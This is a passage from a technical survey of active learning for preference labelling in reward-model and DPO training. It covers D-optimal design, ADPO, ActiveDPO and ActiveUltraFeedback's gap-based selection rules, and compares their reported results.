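As before, $\Delta$ is a pair's feature difference and $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. A small increase in the reward difference raises $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times that increase. The verdict is a weighted coin toss, so its variance is also $p(1-p)$. The information a verdict gives about the reward difference is the square of the first quantity divided by the second, which is again $p(1-p)$. This information is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.09 for a pair with $p = 0.90$ and about 0.01 for a pair with $p = 0.99$.

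The reward difference is the weights multiplied by $\Delta$, so a verdict is informative only about the combination of weights that $\Delta$ picks out. The outer product $\Delta\Delta^\top$, a table of the products of $\Delta$'s entries, records which combination that is. Independent verdicts add up, which gives the information matrix for a batch $S$:

$$H = I + \sum_{i \in S} p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top.$$

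The identity matrix $I$ represents the developer's prior knowledge, here a variance of 1 for each weight. The inverse of $H$ approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, and its diagonal contains their variances.

A D-optimal design is the batch with the largest $\log\det H$. A larger determinant means a smaller confidence ellipsoid, the region of weights that remain plausible (*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2024). Other criteria include G-optimality, which minimises the largest variance among a set of predictions. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimality partly because they don't have to specify in advance which predictions matter.

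The matrix depends on each $p$, and so on the weights that the labels are supposed to reveal. Developers get around this by using their current estimate and updating it after each batch. To build the batch, they usually add one pair at a time, each time taking the pair that raises the log-determinant most. The rise has a simple form:

$$\log\det\big(H + p(1-p)\Delta\Delta^\top\big) - \log\det H = \log\big(1 + p(1-p)\,\Delta^\top H^{-1}\Delta\big).$$

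The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the verdict is hardest to predict. The factor $\Delta^\top H^{-1}\Delta$ is the current variance of the predicted reward difference. It is large when the two responses differ in features that earlier comparisons have not covered, and it shrinks once the batch contains a similar pair. If the responses are almost identical, $\Delta$ is near zero, so the pair scores near zero even though its verdict is hard to predict. Swapping the responses changes the sign of $\Delta$ but not the outer product, so their stored order does not affect the selection, as it can with BADGE and coreset selection.

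The log-determinant has diminishing returns, meaning a pair adds less to a larger batch. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this property to show that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible value, the same guarantee as for BatchBALD.

### Three labels from the pool of six

Before the first label, $H$ is the identity matrix and a pair's score is $p(1-p)$ times the squared length of its feature difference. For F that is 0.24 × (9 + 0.17) = 2.20, twice the score of any other pair. Adding F gives

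$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 3.16 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 1.04 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det H = 3.20.$$

Most of the new information concerns the first feature. A, B and C differ almost entirely on that feature, so their scores fall by about two thirds. E differs mainly on the second feature, so its score falls much less.

| Pair | $p(1-p)$ | Score for the first label | Score for the second | Score for the third |
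|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.248 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.250 | 1.10 | 0.36 | **0.36** |
| D | 0.210 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| E | 0.090 | 0.53 | **0.42** | – |
| F | 0.240 | **2.20** | – | – |

E gets the second label, even though it is the most predictable pair in the pool, because the variance of its reward difference, 4.70, outweighs its factor of 0.09. C gets the third label, which brings the determinant to 3.20 × 1.42 × 1.36 = 6.18, the highest of the twenty possible triples.

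| Rule | Triple | Determinant | Variance of first weight | Variance of second weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | F, E, C | 6.18 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| k-center on prompts, from A | A, F, E | 6.07 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Certainty | E, D, F | 5.18 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Entropy | A, B, C | 4.12 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

The determinant averages 4.75 over all twenty triples, so the entropy rule does worse than a random choice would on average. Its three labels leave the variance of the second weight at 0.99, barely below its starting value, and the second feature is the only one that affects the reward in this pool. The k-center rule comes close to the D-optimal choice, but only because neighboring prompts happen to have similar response differences. If it instead measures distance between the response differences and allows for swaps, it picks A, E and D, and the determinant falls to 3.54. That version treats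 F as covered by A, even though F's longer difference makes it the most useful pair for the information matrix.

Some designs leave out the factor $p(1-p)$. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extend optimal design to questions whose answers are lists of items, and Shen and colleagues adapt a similar rule to pairs by maximising the determinant of $\sum \Delta\Delta^\top$. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that using such a matrix treats the preference model as linear, so the design may not be optimal. On the pool of six, dropping the factor only changes the third label from C to B. Dropping it would matter more for a lopsided pair. A difference of (−1, 6) gives the first response a 99.8% chance of winning, and the pair would score 37 without the factor and 0.09 with it.

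### Reward models

Shen and colleagues apply D-optimal design to reward models, which are not linear in their inputs. Their reward model passes a fixed embedding of the prompt and response through a small network with three hidden layers. They treat the output of the last hidden layer as the features, since the final score is a weighted sum of those numbers.

They also choose the whole batch at once instead of one pair at a time. Each candidate gets a weight of one if chosen and zero if not, and they approximate the determinant by its slope at the point where every candidate is chosen. The batch consists of the pairs with the steepest slopes, which amounts to scoring each pair by $p(1-p)\Delta^\top H^{-1}\Delta$ with $H$ computed from the whole candidate set. On the pool of six, with the identity matrix included, this shortcut again selects F, E and C. It is fast enough to select pairs while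 a user waits, but it never rescores a pair after choosing a similar one. A second version adds the information from earlier labels to the matrix so that a new batch does not repeat old ones.

In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, kept 20,000 candidate comparisons, and had a strong reward model label between 125 and 1,000 of them. They compared the two D-optimal rules with random choice and five other methods: the pairs closest to 50%, the pairs with the largest predicted reward difference, the determinant without $p(1-p)$, BatchBALD, and a coreset method that approximates training on the full data. They tested each trained reward model by how well it ranked 500 new responses to a prompt and how good its top-ranked response was.

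Shen and colleagues report that both D-optimal rules beat the others and varied less between runs, across three language models and on both helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They show the results as curves over five seeds, so the saving is hard to state as a single number. Smaller batches made the D-optimal rules more efficient, but batch size had no clear effect on the other rules.

They repeated the test with cross-prompt comparisons, in which the judge sees two responses to different prompts and picks the one that better answers its own prompt. Every rule became more efficient. The 50% rule improved most, but the D-optimal rules stayed ahead. For a reward model that scores all responses on one scale, such a comparison is just another feature difference. People may find it harder to compare responses to different prompts, such as a limerick and an answer to a tax question, and the judge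 in these experiments was not a person. These labels also do not fit standard DPO, because the $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel only when both responses share a prompt.

Another comparison on Anthropic HH was less favorable to D-optimal design, which started well but then improved little. A likely reason is that $p(1-p)$ hardly varies, since it is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and still 0.21 when $p = 0.7$. In practice, the rule therefore responds mostly to the features and only weakly to the labels collected so far. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* instead attributes the result to the rule making no use of the labels it collects. This is less likely, because the formula given for that baseline re-estimates every $p(1-p)$ from those labels.

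### Carrying the design over to DPO

With DPO there is no reward model to supply the features. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that the policy is log-linear, meaning that the probability of a response is proportional to $\exp(\phi(x,y)\cdot\theta)$ for fixed features $\phi$ and adjustable weights $\theta$. The chance that the first response wins is then

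$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta\cdot\theta - b)\big),$$

where $b$ is the difference between the two log-probabilities under the reference model. This is ordinary logistic regression with a known offset, and the information matrix is the same as before, multiplied by $\beta^2$. At the start of training every $p$ is 0.50, so the rule simply looks for large and varied feature differences.

Their algorithm, ADPO, adds one pair at a time and requests its label immediately. To save computation, they refit the policy only when the number of labels doubles, and score 256 random candidates at each step instead of the whole pool. A variant called ADPO+ estimates $\theta$ from the labels of the entire pool before selecting any pairs, so it can shorten training on an already labeled dataset but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

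Kveton and colleagues prove that, with $d$ features and $n$ labels, the largest error in any pair's implicit reward margin is at most of order

$$d\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, leaving out other logarithmic factors. The proof also assumes that the pool is diverse enough for the best remaining pair to stay nearly as informative as any pair already used. They do not derive how nearly, and a pool with only a few informative pairs could violate the assumption.

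The theorem shows that the error shrinks as labels accumulate, but not that it shrinks faster than under random choice. The bound is also very loose at realistic sizes. With $\beta = 1$, the assumed limits on the features and weights already ensure that no margin can be wrong by more than 2, yet with 4,096 features, $d/\sqrt{n}$ falls to 2 only after about four million labels.

They first tested the method on log-linear policies, using preferences simulated from two sets of labelled images. ADPO's largest margin error was never higher than that of random choice, the certainty rule or an earlier design-based method, and with more labels ADPO beat all three on every measure. ADPO+ matched random choice's best result with less than a quarter of the labels, though it had access to every label in advance.

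Kveton and colleagues tested the methods on language models by training Llama-3.2 3B and Phi-3 on 5,000 pairs from Nectar, a preference dataset. ADPO+ clearly did best on margin size and label likelihood, while ADPO was only among the best three of the five methods at larger budgets. Accuracy, meaning how often the policy ranked the two responses correctly, showed no clear trend. They suspect this is because many of the responses were of similar quality. The pool may also have been too small, because at the largest budget shown, about 4,100 labels, every rule had to select about four fifths of it.

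Lin and colleagues, whose ActiveDPO appeared at ICLR 2026, replace the fixed features with the policy's own gradients. A pair's $\Delta$ becomes the difference between the gradients of the two implicit rewards, taken with LoRA and projected down to 8,192 numbers. The rule picks the pair with the largest

$$\sqrt{\Delta^\top V^{-1} \Delta}, \qquad V = \sum \Delta\Delta^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the pairs already chosen. After each choice they update $V$, so the 50 pairs in a batch differ from one another as well as from earlier batches.

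This leaves out $p(1-p)$, so a pair on which the policy is 99% sure can score as high as one it considers a tie. Labeling such confident pairs is less wasteful if the policy's confidence is often misplaced. The full D-optimal score, like BADGE, gives them less weight and would tend to miss confident mistakes.

A theorem about very wide, fully connected networks justifies the rule by showing that the score above bounds the error in the predicted reward difference. Lin and colleagues argue that the conclusion extends to transformers, the kind of network used in language models. They compared ActiveDPO with random choice, the certainty rule and APO, an earlier design-based method that assumes a linear reward. Each trained policy answered 100 prompts, and the reward model that had supplied the labels scored the answers.

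| Method | Result on Reddit summaries and WebGPT questions |
|---|---|
| ActiveDPO | Highest rewards overall with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B |
| Certainty rule | Good with Gemma-2B, below random in later rounds with Llama-2-7B |
| APO | Inconsistent across models and tasks |

In one comparison, ActiveDPO had lost its lead by the last round, and Lin and colleagues say that selection rules tend to differ less with larger models. They attribute APO's results to its linear reward. But APO also used the original responses, while the other methods received new ones from the updated policy each round, so the comparison with APO does not isolate the effect of the selection rule.

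Lin and colleagues found that performance dropped when gradients had fewer than 8,192 dimensions and did not improve with more. Scaling every gradient to the same norm helped on WebGPT, whose answers vary in length, and made little difference on the summaries. The paper is inconsistent about whether unscaled gradients favour short or long responses, so the result supports scaling but does not explain why it works.

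They also tested whether the useful pairs depend on the policy. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on separate halves of a dataset, then trained both models on each of three sets of preference pairs. The set that helped one model most was the worst for the other. If this holds generally, features from a separate embedding model can miss which pairs would help a particular policy. Gradients are computed from the policy itself, which may justify the extra compute.

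### Settling winners instead of weights

D-optimal design is meant to estimate every weight well, even if the developer only needs to know which response in each pair is better. Suppose the estimated reward difference for one pair is 3, give or take 2, and for another it is 0.1, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole interval is above zero, so the winner is already clear. A rule based only on interval width would still choose the first pair to label next. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* starts from this objection, which also applies to G-optimal design.

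The paper replaces the goal of precise weights with that of predicting the winner of every pair in the pool correctly. If $\theta^*$ holds the true weights and $\lambda$ is the share of labels that each pair receives, the difficulty of a pool is

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_\Delta \frac{\Delta^\top H_\lambda^{-1}\Delta}{(\Delta\cdot\theta^*)^2},$$

where $H_\lambda$ is the information matrix per label. The numerator is the variance of the predicted reward difference and the denominator is the square of the true difference, so a close pair needs a much more precise estimate than a lopsided one.

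Because $\theta^*$ is unknown, the algorithm works in rounds. It estimates the weights, drops the pairs whose winners are clear, and designs the next batch for the rest. The number of labels it needs grows with $\rho^*$, apart from logarithmic factors and some further terms. The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of labels needed by any method with the same guarantee. The gap between this bound and the algorithm's leading term depends on the most lopsided pair. It is a factor of about 1.4 if no response in the pool has more than a 90% chance of winning its pair, and about 19 if the largest reward difference is 5, which gives the better response a 99.3% chance of winning.

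The guarantee requires that the choice of pairs not depend on earlier labels, so the algorithm finishes by labeling all the pairs from its main rounds a second time and fitting the reward model only to the new labels. The guarantee also assumes that no pair is an exact tie. The pool of six violates this assumption because each response in pair C has exactly a 0.50 chance of being preferred, so no number of labels would establish a winner.

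A simpler greedy rule labels the pair with the largest

$$\text{width of the confidence interval} - |\text{estimated reward difference}|,$$

counting the width from the center to one end. On the pool of six it picks F, C and A if the width is one standard error, because E's winner then counts as settled. With two standard errors, E is in doubt again and the rule picks F, C and E, the same triple as D-optimal design. Wide intervals therefore make the rule behave much like the designs it is meant to improve on.

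The paper gives an example where the greedy rule needs far fewer labels. There are $d$ pairs, each testing a different weight, and all the weights are 1 except one, which is a small $\epsilon$. A rule based on G-optimality labels the pairs almost evenly until it has settled the hardest pair, which takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. The greedy rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the greedy rule needs 200 labels and the G-optimality rule needs 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

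Half of those 200 labels, however, go to a pair that the judge splits 52.5% to 47.5%. Getting its winner wrong would barely hurt a policy, so settling every winner may be as poor a use of labels as measuring every weight. The paper's synthetic test has a related weakness, because it counts the pairs whose interval excludes zero, which is close to what the method is designed to achieve. The method beat all five baselines on this count with both 10,048 and 20,000 labels.

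A better test uses the trained reward model to choose among eight new responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two larger reward models rated the greedy rule's choices above every baseline's at all three budgets, over 1,000 prompts and 50 runs. The gains over D-optimal design were among the smaller ones, and some confidence intervals in the comparison included zero.

### Where the assumptions hold

The case for optimal design depends on four assumptions: that the features stay fixed, that the reward is close to a weighted sum of them, that the verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that a better estimate of the reward leads to a better policy.

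Features are easiest to keep fixed for a reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* freezes the language model and trains only the final weights, so the assumption of fixed features holds by construction. Shen and colleagues also use frozen embeddings, but they retrain the small network on top, and the features change each time. That may be one reason smaller batches helped their rules. When the policy itself is being trained, its gradients change after every update, and if the responses are on-policy, the pool changes too. Lin and colleagues keep $V$ current by recomputing the gradients of the pairs they have already chosen, which adds computation.

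Whether rewards are nearly linear depends on the embedding. Shen and colleagues suspect that their method works because embeddings from large language models are already close to linear features, and they acknowledge that it relies on a well-trained embedding. The information matrix can't show whether the reward is linear, because it measures how precisely the labels determine the weights assuming that a weighted sum is correct. It keeps growing with more labels even if no weights fit the judge. For example, if a judge's preferred length depends on the prompt, no single weight on length can capture that preference, however many labels the developer buys.

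The diversity part of the score also distinguishes poorly between candidates when there are far more features than labels. A policy with 4,096 features has 4,096 directions to measure, and gradients projected to 8,192 numbers have twice as many. After ten batches of 50, ActiveDPO can have tested at most 500 of them. Almost every direction is still untested, so random pairs will also point in mostly new directions.

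The Bradley-Terry model's weakest assumption is that every verdict has fresh noise. If the pool of six contained two more copies of F, the greedy D-optimal rule would use all its labels on the three copies, with the third narrowly beating E. This makes sense if the judge decides F afresh each time with 60–40 odds, because repeated labels then give a better estimate of those odds. But a judge who has a settled opinion about F will give the same verdict three times. GPT-4 agreed with itself on more than 90% of pairs when Muldrew and colleagues asked it twice, whereas two independent verdicts with 60–40 odds would agree only 52% of the time. In a finished dataset such as Anthropic HH, each pair has one recorded label, so asking again returns the same one. A developer can forbid exact repeats, as Kveton and colleagues do, but near-duplicates will still get through.

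The evidence is thinnest on whether a better reward estimate gives a better policy. Neither of the two reward-model studies trained a policy, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* calls the question open. Both checked that their reward models picked better responses from a fixed set. This is a useful intermediate step, but a policy in training moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses unlike any in the set. Kveton and colleagues trained policies and found clearer gains in the margins than in ranking accuracy. Only Lin and colleagues report consistently better responses from the policy, and their selection rule drops the factor $p(1-p)$ and recomputes its features as the policy changes.

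There are also theoretical reasons to expect a gap. The determinant gives equal weight to precision in every direction, including directions that only distinguish one bad response from another. And the pairs that best estimate a reward may not be the best for training a policy, which also needs good responses among its training examples.

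## The quality gap between two responses

A comparison can be good training data even if it reveals almost nothing new about the judge. Suppose one answer to a medical question is accurate and the other is dangerously wrong. A decent reward model can predict the verdict, so an uncertainty rule would give the pair low priority. But if the policy sometimes writes answers like the wrong one, training on the pair may well improve it. The pair is useful because of its quality gap, the difference in quality between the two responses as scored by a judge or reward model outside the policy. Some of the largest gains over random selection come from rules that select pairs with large gaps. Other experiments found that small margins work best, though the experiments did not always measure the same quantity.

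### Three kinds of margin

Suppose a judge would score two answers 4.6 and 2.1 out of 5, a measured gap of 2.5. A reward model predicts scores of 4.0 and 2.4, a predicted gap of 1.6. The policy gives the same answers implicit rewards of 0.2 and 0.5, an implicit reward margin of 0.3 in favour of the worse answer. A rule that selects large quality gaps would choose this pair, as would one that selects small implicit margins, but Muldrew and colleagues' certainty rule would probably skip it.

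A developer can calculate the implicit margin before buying a label, but it is zero for every pair until DPO training begins. The predicted gap is also available beforehand, but only if someone has already paid for labels to train the reward model. The measured gap is available only after labeling, and only if the judge scores both responses instead of just picking a winner.

Work on datasets that are already labelled often uses signed margins, subtracting the loser's score from the winner's. A signed margin is positive if the model scores the winner higher and negative if it scores the loser higher, so computing it requires a label.

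### Choosing two responses out of thirty

Melikidze and colleagues built ActiveUltraFeedback, which they presented at ICML 2026, around the predicted gap. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Thirty language models from twelve families each write a response.
2. An ensemble of 20 small networks, all reading the internal representation of one frozen reward model, scores every response. The average is the estimated reward, and the spread between the networks measures epistemic uncertainty.
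3. A selection rule picks two of the thirty responses.
4. The judge, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, scores both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average wins.
5. After each batch of prompts, the ensemble trains on the labels collected so far.

The estimated reward plus or minus one or two times the spread gives a range for each response. An invented example with four responses shows how the rules use these ranges:

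| Response | Estimated reward | Range |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2.0 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| b | 1.8 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| c | 0.0 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| d | −1.5 | −2.0 to −1.0 |

InfoMax picks the pair whose winner is least certain, meaning the pair with the widest gap between the highest and lowest win probabilities that the ranges allow. It chooses c and d, because c's chance of winning could be anywhere from 38% to 97%. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random score for each response from its range and picks the response with the highest score. It then redraws until a different response scores highest, and picks that one as the second. Here it always picks a and b. MaxMinLCB picks the response whose worst case against any rival is best, then the rival most likely to beat it, and also chooses a and b. All three rules come from research on dueling bandits, in which a learner must find the best option by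 comparing two at a time.

Melikidze and colleagues added two rules for choosing pairs with a large gap. DRTS, or double reversed Thompson sampling, takes the highest-scoring response in one random draw and the lowest-scoring in another. It picks a as the better response 74% of the time and b otherwise, and d as the worse response 96% of the time and c otherwise. DeltaUCB, which uses no random draws, picks the pair with the largest gap that the ranges allow. That pair is a and d, with a possible gap of 4.3.

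They applied each rule to the same roughly 60,800 prompts and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting pairs with DPO. They tested it on arithmetic (GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and AlpacaEval 2. They also trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2. In the table, "best of 4" is the UltraFeedback recipe, and the Qwen rule pairs models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The last three columns give the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

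| Rule | Chosen score | Rejected score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean of all four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Best of 4 | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.94 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Best and worst of 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 | 0.289 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Large over small Qwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 | 0.316 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
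| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 | 0.037 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.18 | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 | 0.259 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 | 0.281 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

After DPO, DRTS improved the policy nearly three times as much as random choice did, and InfoMax only about a third as much. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, DRTS and DeltaUCB did better than random choice with 60,000. This is the basis for the claim that they need a sixth of the labels. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for about half of DRTS's mean gain. On the other three tests, DRTS gained 0.083 on average and random choice gained 0.036.

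In a lay summary for the conference, Melikidze and colleagues explain that a model can learn more from clear contrasts than from comparisons between two very similar answers. The scores fit this explanation. DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses but paired them with others nearly as good. InfoMax mostly chose responses from older, smaller models, whose erratic quality made the ensemble uncertain. DTS's chosen responses scored slightly higher than DRTS's, so the quality of the chosen response can't explain DRTS's advantage over DTS.

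However, the gains rose with the gap only up to about 1.6 and then leveled off. The rule with the largest gap did slightly worse than DRTS.

The Qwen rule produced the largest DPO gain without requiring any labels, which raises the question of how much active learning gains from purchasing them. DRTS and DeltaUCB also tend to choose pairs whose winner the ensemble can already predict. In the example, a has at least a 94% chance of beating d, even if both estimates are off by as much as their ranges allow. Comparing training on the ensemble's predicted winners with training on purchased labels would show how much the labels add.

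### Where the advantage shrinks

The rules ranked differently when used to train reward models. InfoMax beat random choice, and the Qwen rule did far worse than every other rule. Melikidze and colleagues think reward models need diversity more than large gaps. Random choice draws evenly on all thirty models, while the Qwen rule always compares the same two. A reward model trained on the Qwen rule's pairs could do well in training just by learning to recognise the larger model's style.

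The advantage of DRTS and DeltaUCB on reward models may not be real. Over five repeats with different random seeds, DRTS averaged 0.277 and DeltaUCB 0.282, about the same as the single run with random choice. On a larger set of prompts from the Tulu 3 project, random choice scored 0.360, between DRTS at 0.348 and DeltaUCB at 0.383.

The DPO advantage held up much better. The repeats averaged gains of 0.114 and 0.101, slightly below the main results but still more than twice the gain from random choice. The main results are probably somewhat inflated because the team tried twelve settings for each active rule and kept those that scored best on the same benchmarks, while random choice had no such settings to tune.

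They also trained policies with two alternatives to DPO. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss, and SimPO drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over the length of the response. The table gives the mean improvement on the same four tests.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| Best of 4 | 0.036 | 0.135 | 0.181 |
| Large over small Qwen | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
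| InfoMax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

With SimPO, DRTS beat random choice by only 0.015, which equals the standard deviation between seeds. Random choice needed far more pairs to come that close, so choosing pairs with a large gap could still save labels. But a developer who could label the full dataset would have gained more by switching from DPO to SimPO with random pairs than by keeping DPO and switching to DRTS.

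The variety of models in the pool matters too, because a selection rule can't find a large gap if every response is good. With only the fifteen largest models, DRTS's mean gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017, about the same as InfoMax's. With the five largest and five smallest, it was 0.090.

The language model that supplied all the labels is one of the thirty models in the pool, so it also wrote some of the responses. The ensemble's frozen reward model was trained on preference data before the experiment, and the count of labels saved excludes that data. In a field with no good reward model, the ensemble's early estimates would probably be much worse. The method also requests a label for one comparison per prompt, even when all thirty responses are equally good.

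### The delta learning hypothesis

The idea of looking for large gaps comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that a policy can improve by learning to prefer a weak response to an even weaker one, although imitating the better of the two would make it worse. Under their hypothesis, preference training can lift a policy above the level of the chosen response, even when that response is no better than what the policy can already produce.

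The simplest test counts bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced 5.9 per response before training. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO training that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and training on pairs where both responses had three headings left it about the same as before training. The policy learned the direction of the preference, but the pairs did not specify a target number of headings.

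In a more realistic test, training the 8-billion-parameter Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer the responses of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised its average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which includes responses from much larger models and cost about $10,000 in GPT-4o judgements, raised the same model's average to 63.0. Always labelling the larger Qwen model's response as the better one matched GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5% of pairs.

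Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for simple linear classifiers. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the correct classifier and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Preferring the better teacher's labels to the worse one's can improve the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\ e_c - e_r\rangle,$$

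where each $e$ is the part of a classifier that points away from the correct direction, after scaling the classifier to length one. With cosines of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the student is right about 70% of the time and the teachers 60% and 53%. The left side is 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128. The right side measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own, and for random errors in many dimensions it is close to zero. The student can therefore learn from two teachers that are both worse than it is, provided training stops before it picks up their errors. Language models trained on similar text may share many mistakes, though, so their errors need not be random in this way.

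The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist. Geng and colleagues tested how the size of the gap matters by training policies on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance improved with the average gap up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made the policy worse. Both used the 72-billion-parameter model's responses as chosen and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model's as rejected. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of rejected responses that were already much better than the policy's own.

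Geng and colleagues' gap of 0.55 and the gap of 0.96 for ActiveUltraFeedback's random pairs are calculated differently, so the small gains from those random pairs don't necessarily conflict with Geng and colleagues' result. Geng and colleagues subtract one model's average score from another's, so prompts on which the smaller model wins count as negative. In ActiveUltraFeedback's random pairs, the chosen response is always the one the judge scores higher, so the gap can't be negative. Two equally good models would have a gap of zero on the first measure and a positive gap on the second.

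### Gaps between a policy's own responses

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested gaps of different sizes between responses from a single model. They sampled 200 responses per prompt and scored them with a reward model, which also served as the judge. For each prompt they kept seven responses: the highest- and lowest-scoring, and those nearest the mean and one and two standard deviations above and below it. These make 21 possible pairs, and they trained a separate policy on each kind of pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Positions are in standard deviations from the mean.

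| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Lowest | 43.1 |
| +2 | −2 | 48.2 |
| +2 | 0 | 47.8 |
| +1 | −1 | 43.7 |
| 0 | −2 | 38.8 |
| +2 | +1 | 34.6 |

Pairs with small reward gaps gave poor results, and pairs with the largest gaps also did badly, though less so. For all four models that Xiao and colleagues tested, rejecting the response two standard deviations below the mean reward gave a better policy than rejecting the lowest-scoring one. Pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses had the lowest training loss, which the researchers take as a possible sign of over-fitting. The lowest-scoring of 200 responses may be so bad that the policy learns to avoid something it rarely writes. The researchers recommend taking the rejected response from only five samples, however many the developer draws to find the chosen one.

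Three of the pairs in the table have gaps of two standard deviations, yet the policies trained on them have win rates ranging from 38.8% to 47.8%. For the same gap, pairs with a better preferred response produced better policies, and the pair at +2 and 0 beat the one at 0 and −2 with all four models. The size of the gap is therefore not enough to predict how useful a pair will be, at least among a policy's own responses.

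Finding these pairs takes 200 assessments per prompt. That is practical with a small reward model but not with a physician, so the results are more useful for deciding what to look for than for reducing the number of labels needed.

A developer can also use predicted gaps to choose prompts. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* samples five responses to each prompt and uses a reward model to predict the chance $p_{ij}$ that response $i$ beats response $j$. The prompt's preference variance is the average of $(p_{ij} - 0.5)^2$ over all pairs, which can't exceed 0.25.

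Preference variance is not very sensitive to one extreme score, unlike the largest gap. If four responses to one prompt have rewards of 3, 3, 0 and 0, the largest gap is 3 and the preference variance is 0.137. If the reward model gives three responses to a second prompt a score of 0 and mistakenly gives the fourth −20, the largest gap is 20 but the variance is 0.125. A rule based on the largest gap would rank the second prompt far above the first, while one based on variance would rank it slightly below.

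The paper compares training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the half of the prompts with the highest variance with training it on the half with the largest gaps, using two datasets and three sizes of reward model. Selecting by variance gave a higher win rate in all six comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.0 points. The paper claims that the advantage widens with the smallest reward model, but its figures don't show this. Compared with random prompts, high-variance prompts improved the length-controlled win rate by 0.2 to 3.4 points, depending on the model and dataset.

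The theory behind the method is weaker than the results. A theorem bounds the size of a prompt's DPO update by a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, calculated from the policy's own implicit rewards. At the first update, those rewards are all zero, so the bound implies that no prompt can change the policy, but labels from an outside judge clearly do change it. A second theorem avoids this problem by using the reward model's variance and adding error terms, but these may be large enough to make the bound uninformative. An upper bound can also show only that low-variance prompts produce small updates, not that high-variance prompts produce large ones.

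### Small margins or large gaps

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence for labelling pairs with small margins. They first trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 10,000 labelled examples, so that its implicit margins were no longer zero. They then used it to generate eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. In one set of experiments, they chose among the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. In another, they took one random pair per prompt and chose among prompts. The reward model PairRM provided the labels.

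In both sets, choosing the pairs with the smallest margins worked better than choosing at random, and choosing those with the largest margins worked worse. In the experiments that chose among prompts, performance fell when Yang and colleagues added the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000.

These results contradict the certainty rule, even though the confident mistakes it is meant to find were fairly common. When Yang and colleagues chose the pair with the largest margin for each prompt, the policy had ranked 37% of those pairs incorrectly. Confident pairs would need an error rate of 50% to match the average update weight of pairs with no margin.

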